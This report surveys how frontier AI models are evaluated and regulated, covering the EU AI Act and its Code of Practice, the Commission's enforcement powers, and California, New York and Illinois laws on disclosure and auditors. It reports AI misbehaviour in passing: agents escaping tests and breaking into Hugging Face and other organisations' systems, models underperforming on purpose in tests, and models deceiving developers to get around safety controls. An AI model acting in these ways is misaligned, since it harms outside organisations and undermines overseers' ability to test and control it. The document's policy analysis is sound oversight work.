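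IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that frontier developers could do the same, because IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build and had fewer dangerous abilities to keep secret. The index also measures openness rather than safety, so a company could earn the point for publishing risk thresholds even if they were far too high.

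### The case for secrecy

Withholding information can protect tests as well as companies' commercial interests. Public test questions can end up in training data, by accident or because a developer puts them there. If a government published its best test of biological ability, every later model might pass without the government learning whether any of them was safe. It would then have to pay scarce experts to write another test.

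Publication can also help attackers. A full report on a successful test might tell them which model to use, how to phrase the request and which step of an attack the model makes easier. Even the choice of questions can reveal what specialists think stops people from making a weapon. Nobody can withdraw this information once it is published, and one capable reader may be enough to cause a disaster. Some American government benchmarks are classified. Secrecy may also lead companies to test more honestly, since a company that expects every bad result to appear in the newspapers has an incentive not to look hard for them.

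These are strong reasons to withhold test questions, successful prompts and transcripts, but much weaker reasons to withhold the type of task, the number of questions and attempts, the level of access, the human comparison, the error rates or the conclusion. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing its methods and what access the auditors had. The hacking tests of November 2024 show that partial disclosure can work. Most of Britain's tasks were private, but readers could still see that Claude's improvement at apprentice level was due to a single task, and could discount it.

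Companies have also shown that they can discuss sensitive subjects without revealing too much. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described how they protect their model weights from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing other information.

With partial disclosure, readers can't check whether the hidden questions measure the right thing, so a second team with permission to see them would have to. Sometimes the conclusion itself may be sensitive too, and Britain withheld its biology findings entirely. But saying only whether a model had reached expert level would probably give an attacker little help, and the public would have learned much more from that than from silence.

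### Confidential reporting to governments

Kolt and colleagues proposed that companies disclose different information to different groups. Only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, including data, computing power and methods. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive the results of safety tests, evidence of dangerous abilities, reports of accidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. If a customer misused a model, for instance, competitors would learn how the misuse happened but not how the company had built the model. Reports to competitors could leave out the company's name, although competitors might guess it from the tests.

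Participation in the system could be voluntary at first. Companies might pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they met their obligations. A law could later penalize false reports and protect companies from liability arising from reporting.

This would give governments information they could not get from a product's public interface, and would let developers learn from each other's failures. Its main weakness is that a company can report only what it has tested. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to disclose results might discourage rigorous testing. Liability protection reduces this problem, but companies could still fear embarrassing results, so a government would probably need to require testing as well. Officials would also need the expertise to understand the reports and the security to protect them.

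Under the proposal, the public would still see very little. Independent experts could advise the government, but outsiders would not know whether it had ignored their advice. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the other researchers were also based, and the proposal gives weight to companies' concerns about publicity. It could improve the legal authority to evaluate, the first of the five conditions, without doing much to get findings disclosed, the fourth.

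### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence. Early rules may be wrong and hard to change. The first drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them later. A law could also make weak testing permanent by requiring audits without specifying what access auditors should have. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. If lawmakers had written it into the rules, auditors might have found it difficult to get access to more than inputs and outputs.

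Waiting is risky because some mistakes, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, are irreversible. Evidence can also arrive suddenly, as it did with o3.

Britain built an institute to gather evidence and postponed legislation. The EU passed binding duties in the AI Act and left the technical details to a code that it could revise more easily. California's legislature also passed binding duties, but the governor vetoed them. Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to bear the burden of uncertainty, while Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to learn more about the models before settling on detailed rules.

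The argument for waiting is strongest against rules that fix a particular test or threshold, because the science behind them was likely to change. It is much weaker against a duty to report results or give evaluators access. Such a duty has drawbacks, such as paperwork and the risk of leaks, but a government can repeal it fairly easily if it proves unnecessary. Waiting for better evidence also makes sense only if someone can collect it. In 2024 much of that evidence was inside the companies, and the institutes could see it only if the companies agreed.

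## The European Union: a legal duty to evaluate, and its enforcement

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a model, test it and fine a developer that refuses. Its AI Office does this work. But developers still choose most of the tests, and in the first four months of enforcement the Commission mainly asked them questions.

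### Which models count

The strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or effects are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

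Developers can estimate that figure in advance with a common rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four times the EU threshold.

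Computing power is a crude measure of a model's danger, but it is good enough for the threshold's main purpose, which is to determine which developers must evaluate their models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists developments that make the measure less reliable: more efficient training, reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In response, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold or change the threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that it has to argue from the model's capabilities.

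### A duty to follow protocols that did not exist

*Article 55* requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, including by red-teaming, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and the hardware they run on from cyberattack.

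When the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, no standards body had published a protocol for measuring whether a model helps people to build a weapon or break into a network. Developers had public benchmarks of uneven quality, and the British institute's Inspect software had been free to use for about a month. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how companies should manage their AI work but contains no test of dangerous abilities. NIST's draft guidance on misuse, published the month after the Act was adopted, set no passing score. The Act's vague wording on protocols and tools left room for the science to improve, but someone had to choose the tests in the meantime.

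European AI standards have come slowly. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but not for general-purpose models. The two bodies missed their 2025 deadline. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

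Article 55 allows developers of general-purpose models to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is written at the Commission's request, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A developer that uses neither the code nor a standard has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

### How the Code took shape and who signed it

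Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio as chair of one working group, drafted the Code of Practice in consultation with companies, academics and civil society groups. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research among the systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had cut the compulsory list to four risks and moved discrimination to a list that developers only had to consider. The final version was due in May but appeared on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties took effect. It had ten safety commitments, down from 16.

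The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs, but signing brings a small advantage because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

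### From a company's framework to its model report

The Safety and Security chapter requires companies to show a regulator the kind of safety framework they promised at Seoul. The framework must sort each risk into tiers defined by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier beyond what the model has already reached. The company sets the tiers and explains why it chose them.

It then works through a series of steps for each model. Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that is unusually good at biology.

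1. The developer identifies the risks. Every signatory has to examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how the harm could come about. For the biology model, the scenario is the threat model.
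2. It analyses each risk. Some of the evidence has nothing to do with the particular model, such as research literature and records of past incidents. The rest comes from evaluations, which may include question sets, red-teaming and trials of human uplift. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, as a probability, a score or a description in words.
3. It brings in independent evaluators alongside its own staff. It can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but then it has to allow for the extra uncertainty.
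4. It compares the results with its tiers and leaves a safety margin for errors in the tests. If it judges the risk acceptable, it may go ahead. If not, it has to add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back.
5. It sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the day of release. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

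An appendix to the Code addresses many of the faults in the tests of 2024. It requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could manage. Testers also have to guard against models that underperform on purpose. The Code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. That much time would have helped the British team that ran out of time when testing o1.

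After release, signatories must give some outside researchers free access to their models, including versions with few safeguards, and must not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules. Longpre and colleagues had asked for much of this. The duty to state when the reasoning would fail is also close to Barnett and Thiergart's proposal that developers declare their assumptions.

However, the Code doesn't set the questions, a minimum sample or a passing score. Two developers with equally dangerous models could follow every step and reach opposite decisions because one had set its tiers higher. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the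 choices visible without dictating them. The model report already gives the AI Office some of this information, since the company has to justify its tiers and its decision to release, but outsiders see much less of it.

### What the public can read

The AI Office receives the full framework and model reports. The public gets summaries, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report has to describe the results and the safeguards, but only at a high level. (Some American states have since passed laws with similar disclosure duties.)

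Article 55 also applies the Act's confidentiality rules to whatever the Commission obtains. Some of this secrecy is justified, but because of it a reader could learn that a model had stayed below a tier without learning how many questions the testers asked, how hard they tried, or what score would have reached that tier.

### The Commission's own powers

The Commission can act at four levels, each with its own conditions.

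| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether a developer complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary; for safeguards against systemic risk, after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
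| 101 | Fine the developer | For intentional or negligent breaches, including refusal of access |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the first of these the foundation of enforcement, because without reliable information the AI Office can't tell whether a developer is meeting its duties. The second is the larger change from 2024. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can run its own tests after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such a test by sending the AI Office an alert.

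*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission may also ask for everything that the developer's own employees can use. The developer must remove technical obstacles that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed at which the model must run. The American and British institutes had none of these rights in 2024. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging the tests, which would help keep the test questions out of future training data.

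When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners or staff with AI developers, and whether they have had contracts with them in the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because specialist evaluators often work with developers, as METR has with OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the regulation does not automatically exclude experts who have such ties.

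Article 93 contains the most drastic powers, which cover restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

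Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The AI Office may receive the report on the day the model goes on sale, and it chooses which models to test. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office began holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers in 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as its "first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve. The Commission soon used one of those powers, the formal request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler,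 whose firm represents developers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". The title is misleading, because a developer that fails to comply with a request under Article 91 risks a fine.

The AI Office sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. It also contacted more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On this account, most of the requests concerned copyright and training data rather than dangerous abilities, though press reports often cite the figure of 30 as a sign of how active the AI Office has been.

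The harder cases arose from testing incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalling models as a possibility in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

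In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. In its account of that report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

The Commission sent the two companies further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their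 agents were doing. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the five days begin only when they become aware of their model's involvement.

Virkkunen also described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, but Article 55 does not mention outsiders. The requirement, with its two exceptions, comes from the Code, so a developer that had not signed the Code could argue that it had complied with the Act in another way.

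Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the answers, and nobody had yet paid a fine.

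### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic depend on whether an exemption applies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no power over accidents during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also think the current rules do not cover testing, and they regard this as a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected.

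The Commission disagrees. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Regnier says it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it covers risks that may stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggested more narrowly that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

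The answer may depend on whether the developer had already released the model in Europe. If it had, the exemption looks weak. If the model had never been released, the definition seems to exclude it, and the Commission would have to explain how Article 55 can apply to something that is not legally a general-purpose model. The question matters well beyond the two cases, because an agent can attack someone else's computers before any customer has used it, and a law that applied only from release would not cover such an attack.

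### Who does the testing in Brussels

The AI Office employs around 125 people, who work on copyright, transparency and overseeing some AI products as well as testing models. The British institute's technical staff alone number more than 100. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the office also has outside help, including a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

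The office also buys outside expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, covering the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess, wider risks to society, and software for testing agents. Contracting is a sensible way for a small office to get specialists in pathogens or hacking, but the sum is modest compared with the British institute's £66 million a year.

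The EU is constrained by access to models as well as by staffing. It took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, following American export control orders, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The power to demand a model's weights is less useful if another government can stop the developer from handing them over. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would shorten the wait if the companies and the US government agreed.

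Benifei wants more technical staff and political backing for the office, and Regnier answers that the rules are "fully fit for purpose". Both can be right, because Benifei's complaint is mostly about enforcement rather than the rules.

Businesses make the opposite criticism, that the Act requires too much. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on its main duties. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models. But the safety duties apply to few firms. In December 2024 the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reported that only "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk, and these have the resources for a month of testing. Small companies that build on such models mostly face lighter documentation rules, or none.

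### How the regime does on the five conditions

The EU clearly meets the first condition, legal authority. It can demand a model, its weights and its documentation, and fine a company that refuses. No government had comparable powers over dangerous capabilities in December 2024. It is unclear whether these powers cover a model that is still in testing.

It partly meets the second. Anyone can read the Code and object to it, but the Code describes a procedure. The tests and thresholds are in company documents that the public sees only in summary.

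The Code explicitly sets the right requirements for valid and repeatable results, but nobody outside the companies and the AI Office can yet tell whether developers meet them. The office could provide the independent replication that was missing in 2024 by rerunning a developer's test with full access to the model, but it has too few staff to do this regularly.

Disclosure is partial at best. Companies edit the summaries they publish, and Article 92 does not require the AI Office to publish its findings. The Commission claimed that its rules had already forced developers to hand over information, but Regnier declined to give details.

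The fifth condition, a consequence for release, exists in law at two levels. A signatory has to hold back a model whose risk it judges unacceptable, though it makes that judgment using risk tiers it drew up itself. The Commission can overrule a company that judges badly, if it is willing to confront American companies whose technology Europe relies on. An EU official conceded to AFP that the bloc might hesitate before using its full powers against them.

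## American state laws: from a vetoed bill to disclosure and audits

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier AI come from the states. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which lets developers choose their own tests but requires them to publish what they do. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. By November 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, Newsom was promoting recommendations that revived parts of SB 1047.

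### SB 1047 and the argument over timing

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut down any model under their control, and assess before release whether the model could cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

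The bill would also have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check its compliance, according to the text on the legislative tracker LegiPlex. The state's Attorney General could have read the full report on request.

Supporters, including Wiener, pointed out that the leading companies had already promised to do much of this testing, so the bill would mainly require them to keep their promises. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Opponents argued that it would discourage developers from publishing model weights and that such rules belonged at the federal level.

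In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any rules to be based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

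The disagreement was largely about whether to legislate before reliable tests existed. Applying a ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk" requires somebody to estimate the risk, and in 2024 nobody could do so with much confidence. Opponents could fairly say that a developer would not know whether it had complied. Supporters could answer that courts apply vague standards of reasonable care to other dangerous activities, and that the company creating the risk should bear the uncertainty.

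That problem affected the release ban much more than the rest of the bill, which the veto also stopped. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, even if the tests are poor.

### "Trust but verify"

CalMatters (2025) reported that Newsom formed an expert group when he vetoed the bill. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared in June. It warned that early design choices in both technology and policy are hard to reverse, and proposed starting with transparency. Companies would publish information about their systems under clear standards developed by policymakers, and independent outsiders would evaluate the models.

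*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes this as a response to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a way to check it. This produces some of the evidence needed for later laws.

SB 53 put the first half of this into practice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main duties:

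- **Frameworks.** A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it sets risk thresholds, assesses models against them and applies safeguards. It must follow the framework and review it at least once a year.
- **Transparency reports.** Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish its capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety assessments.
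- **Internal use.** Every three months, or on another schedule it has given the state, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models.
- **Incidents.** Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Whistleblowers.** Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who report catastrophic risks, and must give them an internal channel for doing so.

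The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it classifies those with annual revenue above $500 million as large. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. A developer using as much training data as Meta used for Llama 3.1 would need a model of about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach it, more than two and a half times the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Newsom had objected to SB 1047's focus on the largest models, but he accepted the same focus in this law. The focus does less harm in a disclosure law, because if the law misses a dangerous small model, the state doesn't receive a report on it, but the model isn't wrongly treated as safe.

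### Disclosure without a prescribed test

SB 53 requires developers to disclose their methods but does not specify which ones to use. Suppose one company tests for biological risk with a laboratory trial of 200 novices and another with 100 multiple-choice questions. Both can comply, as long as each publishes an honest account and does what it says. Readers can see that the second test is weaker, but the state cannot reject it for that reason.

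SB 53 makes a developer's published framework enforceable. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish the required documents, fails to report an incident or makes materially false statements about its compliance. For the smallest company the law counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company can also change its promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause development less than two months after the law took effect.

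John Bailey's comparison of the three states' laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But the law could have set minimum requirements that would still apply if the benchmarks changed, such as stating how many attempts the testers made. Singer and colleagues treat how detailed frameworks must be as one of the main questions California still has to settle.

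SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the EU's AI Act, whose application to models still in testing is disputed. California expects developers to submit summaries of the risks from models that no customer has used, but the summaries are confidential, so the public does not learn what they contain.

The incident rules turned out to be too narrow. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but an agent that breaks into another company's computers may not count if nobody is injured. In May 2025, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, a background paper by the state Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment,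 though potentially catastrophic. Eighteen months later, Singer and colleagues called them serious, documented concerns and listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needed to fix.

### New York and Illinois

SB 53 became a model for other states. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

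Illinois's SB 315 adds the compulsory outside check that California has not required. From 2028, developers there will need an independent audit every year.

| Law | Starts | What developers disclose | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Annual audit from 2026, with the full report open to the Attorney General |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework and transparency reports; incidents and internal risks to the state | No compulsory audit |
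| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety protocols; incidents to the state | State oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Safety framework; incidents to the state | Annual independent audit |

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The drafters had delayed the start of the audits to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits, but Wiener predicted in February 2026 that the requirement could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

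### Rules for auditors before there is a duty to audit

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit in California of compliance with the state's AI laws must be on the register, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. To qualify, an auditor must show a state agency that it can assess the risks of AI systems and choose suitable ways to measure them. The agency can suspend or remove an auditor for reasons such as conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

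Under California's new AI laws, a company can for now remain solely responsible for evaluating its own technology, although CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the laws as designed to prevent this. The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or deploy a model. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards infrastructure for later audit requirements.

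The governor's office called the standards the first in the nation, but this may be wrong. LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) lists a Virginia law on independent verification organisations as enacted in April, five months earlier.

### What an auditor can certify

SB 813 mostly lets verifiers decide what to measure a model against, and they propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. The state agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups of company engineers and safety experts, but it does not have to write a test or set a passing score.

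Earlier versions of the bill gave the state a larger role. One would have created a state commission to develop standards for auditors. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis describes an "advanced safety standard" for models that went well beyond the minimum requirements. Legislators removed the commission and the standards on 24 August, about two weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

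The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed that change but still opposed the bill. It argued that California was approving auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit or what an audit should examine. SB 813 does not require applicants to have minimum experience, a recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. State approval could therefore give auditors credibility they do not deserve, and favour some methods before the field has tested them.

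This is a strong criticism of the law's wording, and it fits what researchers found about the tests of 2024. The alliance's alternative is less convincing. It wanted companies to rely on international standards, risk management programmes and impact assessments, but companies carry out most of those assessments themselves. Waiting for international standards would also have delayed outside checks without producing a test for dangerous abilities.

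An auditor can do useful work without such a test if the claim is narrow enough. Suppose a framework commits a developer to testing every new model for hacking ability, using a version without safeguards, and to delaying release if the model solves more than 40% of a fixed set of tasks. An auditor could establish several things:

1. Whether the company ran the test on the model it released, rather than on an earlier version.
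2. Whether the logs support the published score.
3. Whether the company disabled the safeguards and tried as hard as it had promised to bring out the model's abilities.
4. Whether it followed its own rule on release.

None of these shows that 40% is a sensible limit or that the tasks resemble a real attack. A company with a lax framework could pass its audit easily, while a more cautious competitor could fail for missing one of the many tests it had promised. Passing would show only that the first company had followed its own framework, so a certificate that called its model safe would mislead readers.

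AB 1405 mostly directs auditors towards the narrower claim, since the audits it covers examine a company's controls and processes for complying with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, each audit report must give its scope, results and limitations, list any remedies for failures, and say whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Verifiers under SB 813 must also be able to assess a model's risks, the task for which the lack of an agreed method matters most.

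The public may see little of what auditors find under AB 1405 or what verifiers find under SB 813. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company. SB 813 requires each verifier to send the state an annual summary of its methods and of changes in its funding, but does not require the verifier to publish what it found about a particular model.

### Who pays and who chooses

A company may pay its own verifier at market rates, but the fee must not depend on the result. Even with this rule, the verifier has an interest in being hired again.

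Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The remark is useful evidence because METR gains nothing by casting doubt on its own independence. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a stronger claim by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, that numerous safety groups privately agreed with a statement criticising Anthropic but felt unable to sign it without risking relationships or future funding. That claim deserves more caution because the groups are anonymous, and Hendrycks signed the statement himself and has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

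Paying for investigations is also a problem. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on a California State Senate website. The model METR used came from the same family as the one involved in the attack. Few nonprofits could pay that much for a single inquiry, so a rule against accepting help from developers might have prevented the investigation. But accepting the free access left METR dependent on the company it was investigating for both the evidence and a tool for analysing it.

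AB 1405 deals with the more obvious conflicts of interest. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. A stricter earlier version barred auditors from accepting a job with the company for a year after the audit. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules. This makes sense for conflicts of interest, which their profession already regulates, but an accounting licence does not show that somebody can judge a test of biological risk.

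These rules do not stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor. Since verifiers propose their own methods, some will probably be easier to satisfy than others. Take a borderline model that each verifier has a 20% chance of passing, independently of the rest. If *n* verifiers are available, the chance that at least one would pass it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^n$$

With five verifiers, that is 67%. A company that could tell in advance which one was lenient would be more than three times as likely to pass as one that picked at random. These figures are invented. A verifier that passed everything might also lose its reputation and eventually its state approval, but regulators would have to notice the pattern, and serious failures may be too rare to reveal it quickly.

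CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an early version would have let courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing showed otherwise. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. The Business Software Alliance feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits as a defence, making them voluntary in name only. That might be good for public safety if the audits were rigorous.

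If the state assigned the verifier, the company could not shop around, and a strict verifier would have less reason to worry about losing the next contract. In the example, the chance of a pass would fall back to 20%. But the outcome would still depend on which verifier the company was assigned, unless verifiers shared a method that led them to the same conclusion.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

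On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow frontier development and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could solve several problems that the British and American institutes had in 2024. It could follow a model through training instead of receiving a faulty early version shortly before release. It could also watch how the company uses models internally, which matters because the agents that attacked other organisations in 2026 did so during testing. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day, with access that the company can withdraw, may find it harder to criticise them. Under a voluntary pledge, the company also decides whom to admit and what they may publish.

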